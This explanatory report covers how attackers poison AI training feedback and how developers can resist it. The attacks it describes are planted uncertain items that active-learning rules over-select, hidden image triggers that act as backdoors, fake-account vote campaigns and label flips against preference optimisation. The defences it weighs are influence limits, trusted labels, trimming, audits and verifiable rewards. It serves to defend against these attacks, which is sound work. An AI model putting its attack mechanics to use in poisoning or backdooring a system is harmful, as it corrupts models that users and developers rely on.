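Suppose an attacker plants 50 of the day's 10,000 items, and the developers select 200 items that include 40 of the planted ones. The planted share rises from 0.5% of all items to 20% of those selected. A random draw of 200 would include one planted item on average.

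The effect on the system depends on why the developers selected the items. If they train on the 200 without checking them, a fifth of the training examples come from the attacker. If they send the 200 to reviewers, the rule has brought most of the planted items to people's attention. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would reject 32 of the 40 planted items and approve eight, which would then count as trusted labels. Even if they rejected all 40, the attack would have used up ten hours of reviewing at 15 minutes an item.

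Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, measured this effect in systems that classify pictures. They planted images with a hidden pattern in 0.5% of the pool and designed them to make the model uncertain. The images kept their correct labels, so a reviewer would have had no mistake to find. Later, the pattern could make the model put other images in the attacker's chosen class. These are the results on one standard dataset, after the system had selected 10% of the pool in ten rounds:

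| Selection rule | Planted images selected | Test images with the pattern that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest margin | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The entropy rule selected nearly all of its planted images in the first round, when it took only 1% of the pool. Planted images therefore made up about 45% of that batch, which is worse than the 20% in the example.

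But the attacker needed access to the model. When the researchers designed the images on a different model, uncertainty rules selected them about as often as random sampling did. On another dataset, the entropy rule selected only 2% of the planted images that the researchers had not tuned to raise uncertainty, while random sampling selected 13%.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) showed that attacks on active learning can work even when people supply the labels. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), attackers had 94.8% success in controlling which items the system selected, even though clean items outnumbered planted ones 50 to one.

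Developers can make selection less predictable by drawing some items at random or by switching between rules. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, reports that randomised selection reduces how often a system picks planted items. This gives up some of the benefit of selection, but the loss is small where a rule barely beats random sampling. Random draws also don't disadvantage honest users with unusual views, because the draw ignores their opinions.

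### Limiting each person's influence

If all 50 planted items come from one account and the developers select at most two items per account, the attacker's share of the 200 selected items falls from 20% to 1%. If the attacker spreads them evenly across 25 accounts, the limit excludes none of the planted items.

Developers can also limit how far one person can move a score. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) require that removing any one voter change each score by no more than a set amount, L. Neither the average nor the median meets this requirement, because when only one person has rated an answer, both equal that person's rating.

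One of their solutions is to choose the score z that minimises:

z²/(2L) + sum of the distances between z and each rating

The first term pulls the score towards zero, the neutral starting point, and each rating pulls it with a force of 1, however extreme the rating is. If L is 0.1, one rating of 100 moves the score from 0 to 0.1, and ten such ratings move it to 1. Once a person's rating is beyond the resulting score, they therefore gain nothing by exaggerating it further.

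Limiting how far each account can move the score stops a single user like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, provided the limit covers everything the person submits on a subject and not just each vote. It only slows down an attacker with many accounts, because 100 accounts can move the score 100 times as far as one. Such accounts can be cheap to create, and Allouah and colleagues note that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

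Limiting each person's influence hurts honest users most when few people know a subject. If one speaker of a rare language corrects a translation, the correction counts as little as a lone attacker's false vote. The researchers proved that when enough people vote, a more elaborate version of their method recovers a preference that everyone shares, but they suspect that no method with such limits can guarantee the same for a majority's preference. Developers could raise the limit for people whose earlier corrections were right, but an attacker can also earn a higher limit by submitting correct feedback over time.

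### Trusted labels against a coordinated group

When attackers control many accounts, honest users may be outnumbered, and in that case counting votes won't identify them. Developers can compare each group's ratings with a few careful judgments of their own.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that developers can get useful ratings even if most raters are working together to mislead the system. If 20% of raters are reliable and broadly agree with one another, they form one of at most five separate groups of that size. The developers rate some randomly chosen items themselves and keep the group that agrees with them best.

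The developers can't skip their own ratings, because an attacker could create a dishonest group whose votes follow the same pattern as the honest group's but with the items swapped around. Nothing in the votes would show which group was honest. The developers should also make their ratings after the others have voted, so that attackers can't adapt to those ratings.

The number of judgments the developers need doesn't grow with the number of raters. Suppose they want the best 10% of items, with an average quality within 0.1 of perfect selection on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives about 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 judgments, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 200 items a day, the reviewers would need five days.

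The theory requires many more ratings from the other raters. If half are reliable, the corresponding formula gives 1/(0.1 × 0.5³ × 0.1⁴) = 800,000 ratings from each person. The researchers say this requirement is probably higher than necessary, but the proof is still more useful as evidence that the problem can be solved than as a practical method. It also assumes that raters judge randomly assigned items, whereas users choose what to vote on and attackers can concentrate on one subject.

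This method counts reviewers as reliable if they agree with the developers, so when honest people who share an unusual view form their own group, it discards that group along with the attackers' groups. Influence functions compare labels with a trusted set in a different way and carry a similar risk. Developers can reduce this risk by using trusted labels from people with different views, and by rejecting groups only for mistakes on questions with established answers.

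### Leaving out the comparisons that could do most harm

Robust aggregation means combining labels in a way that limits the damage from false ones. Before training, developers can calculate the effect of reversing each label, just as attackers can. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose reversal would change the policy's training most, where K is the largest number of labels an attacker might have reversed. A softer version gives these comparisons less weight instead.

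Suppose an attacker can reverse K = 50 labels in a dataset of 10,000. Reversing one of the 50 most influential labels changes the training push by 1, and reversing any other label changes it by 0.2. Without a defence, the attacker can change the average push by 50 × 1/10,000 = 0.005. Trimming the 50 most influential labels reduces this to 50 × 0.2/9,950, or about 0.001.

However, removing the 50 comparisons also changes what the policy learns when nobody has attacked it. The paper's simplest bound on this change is (50 × 0.2 + 50 × 1)/10,000 = 0.006. Adding the remaining 0.001 gives a guaranteed limit of 0.007, which is worse than the 0.005 without any defence. With this bound, the defence makes the limit worse for any set of scores, because the bound always includes the full influence of the removed comparisons.

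Trimming can still help, because the real change is often much smaller than the bound. If the policy already gives every correct label a 90% chance, each label pushes the policy with only a tenth of its possible strength. The loss from trimming is then at most 0.0006, and the total is 0.0016. The researchers report that trimming helps most when the attacker reverses the most influential labels, and that the softer version keeps more of the honest data.

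The method doesn't consider which answer won, so it doesn't single out people who disagree with the majority. But it removes comparisons between very different answers, which can be the most informative. If people with unusual needs ask questions that produce such comparisons, the method removes their feedback too. A high guess for K removes more of this feedback, while a low guess leaves more of the attack in place. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who add new comparisons.

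### Making honesty worthwhile

Some people mislead a system because they want its answers to suit them. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that existing methods aren't strategyproof. In the worst case, one dishonest person could make the result almost worthless for the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about.

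Suppose five people give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3. If the last person claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises to 22, but the median stays at 3. The researchers' method estimates each person's weights from their comparisons and takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error.

This makes lying nearly pointless only under strong assumptions. Each person must label enough varied comparisons, and the policy must be able to adjust every feature separately. Without these assumptions, the researchers proved that any fully strategyproof method can do very badly. With ten people, it may achieve only a tenth of the best possible average benefit, because it must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

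The median can also encourage lying if people have other motives. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), each person wants the system to adopt their own rating, so they try to guess the middle one, and everyone may settle on a rating that nobody believes.

Honest people with unusual views lose influence under the median. If two of five reviewers need very warm replies and three don't, the median stays the same however strong that need is. An average would reflect the strength of that need, but it would also reward exaggeration.

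Developers can instead pay people for honest feedback, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. If the payment depends on agreement with other people, honest dissenters earn less. Neither approach stops someone who wants the system to do harm, since that person can report their preferences truthfully.

### Waiting and checking

Delayed learning means holding feedback before training on it. This gives developers time to notice a burst of votes from new accounts and reviewers time to gather evidence through random audits. Suppose an attacker plants 50 of 10,000 items every day and reviewers audit 20 random items a day. The chance of finding at least one planted item is 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5% on the first day and 95% after 30 days.

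Developers can find a planted item without recognising it as part of an attack. Those 600 checks would include about three planted items. If 13% of ordinary labels are wrong, as in Min and colleagues' random sample, they would also include nearly 80 honest mistakes. To tell the two apart, the developers have to look for errors that share a subject, a direction or a group of accounts, and then check more items like them. Audits can also miss planted items whose labels are correct, as in the picture experiments.

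Waiting before the system learns from feedback works best against someone who attacks quickly with new accounts, and does little against someone who first builds up a normal history. It also makes everyone's corrections take effect later. If the developers also wait for other users to confirm a correction, people with rare needs wait longest and may never get enough confirmations.

Random audits burden honest users less, because their views don't affect whether a reviewer checks their feedback. Random audits are also harder for attackers to plan around. But the auditor has to consider whether a label could be an honest judgment, not just whether other people agree with it.

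### Rewards without votes

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by running code against tests or comparing the result of a calculation with the known answer. Sanderson and colleagues point out that training on rewards from these checks leaves an attacker no preference labels to poison, so it stops attacks through votes whether they come from one account or thousands. It doesn't protect the examples used in earlier training stages, and someone could still tamper with the checks.

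The check also has to cover the property under attack. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the secure and insecure programs both did what the user had asked, so both would have passed a test of whether the code worked. A separate test for the security flaw would have distinguished them.

Whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so developers can check it with a program without ignoring honest users who have unusual views. But a program can't check which reply a nervous speaker would find more helpful. If developers trained only on rewards that a program can check, neither people who want brisk replies nor people who want warm ones could influence how the system responds.
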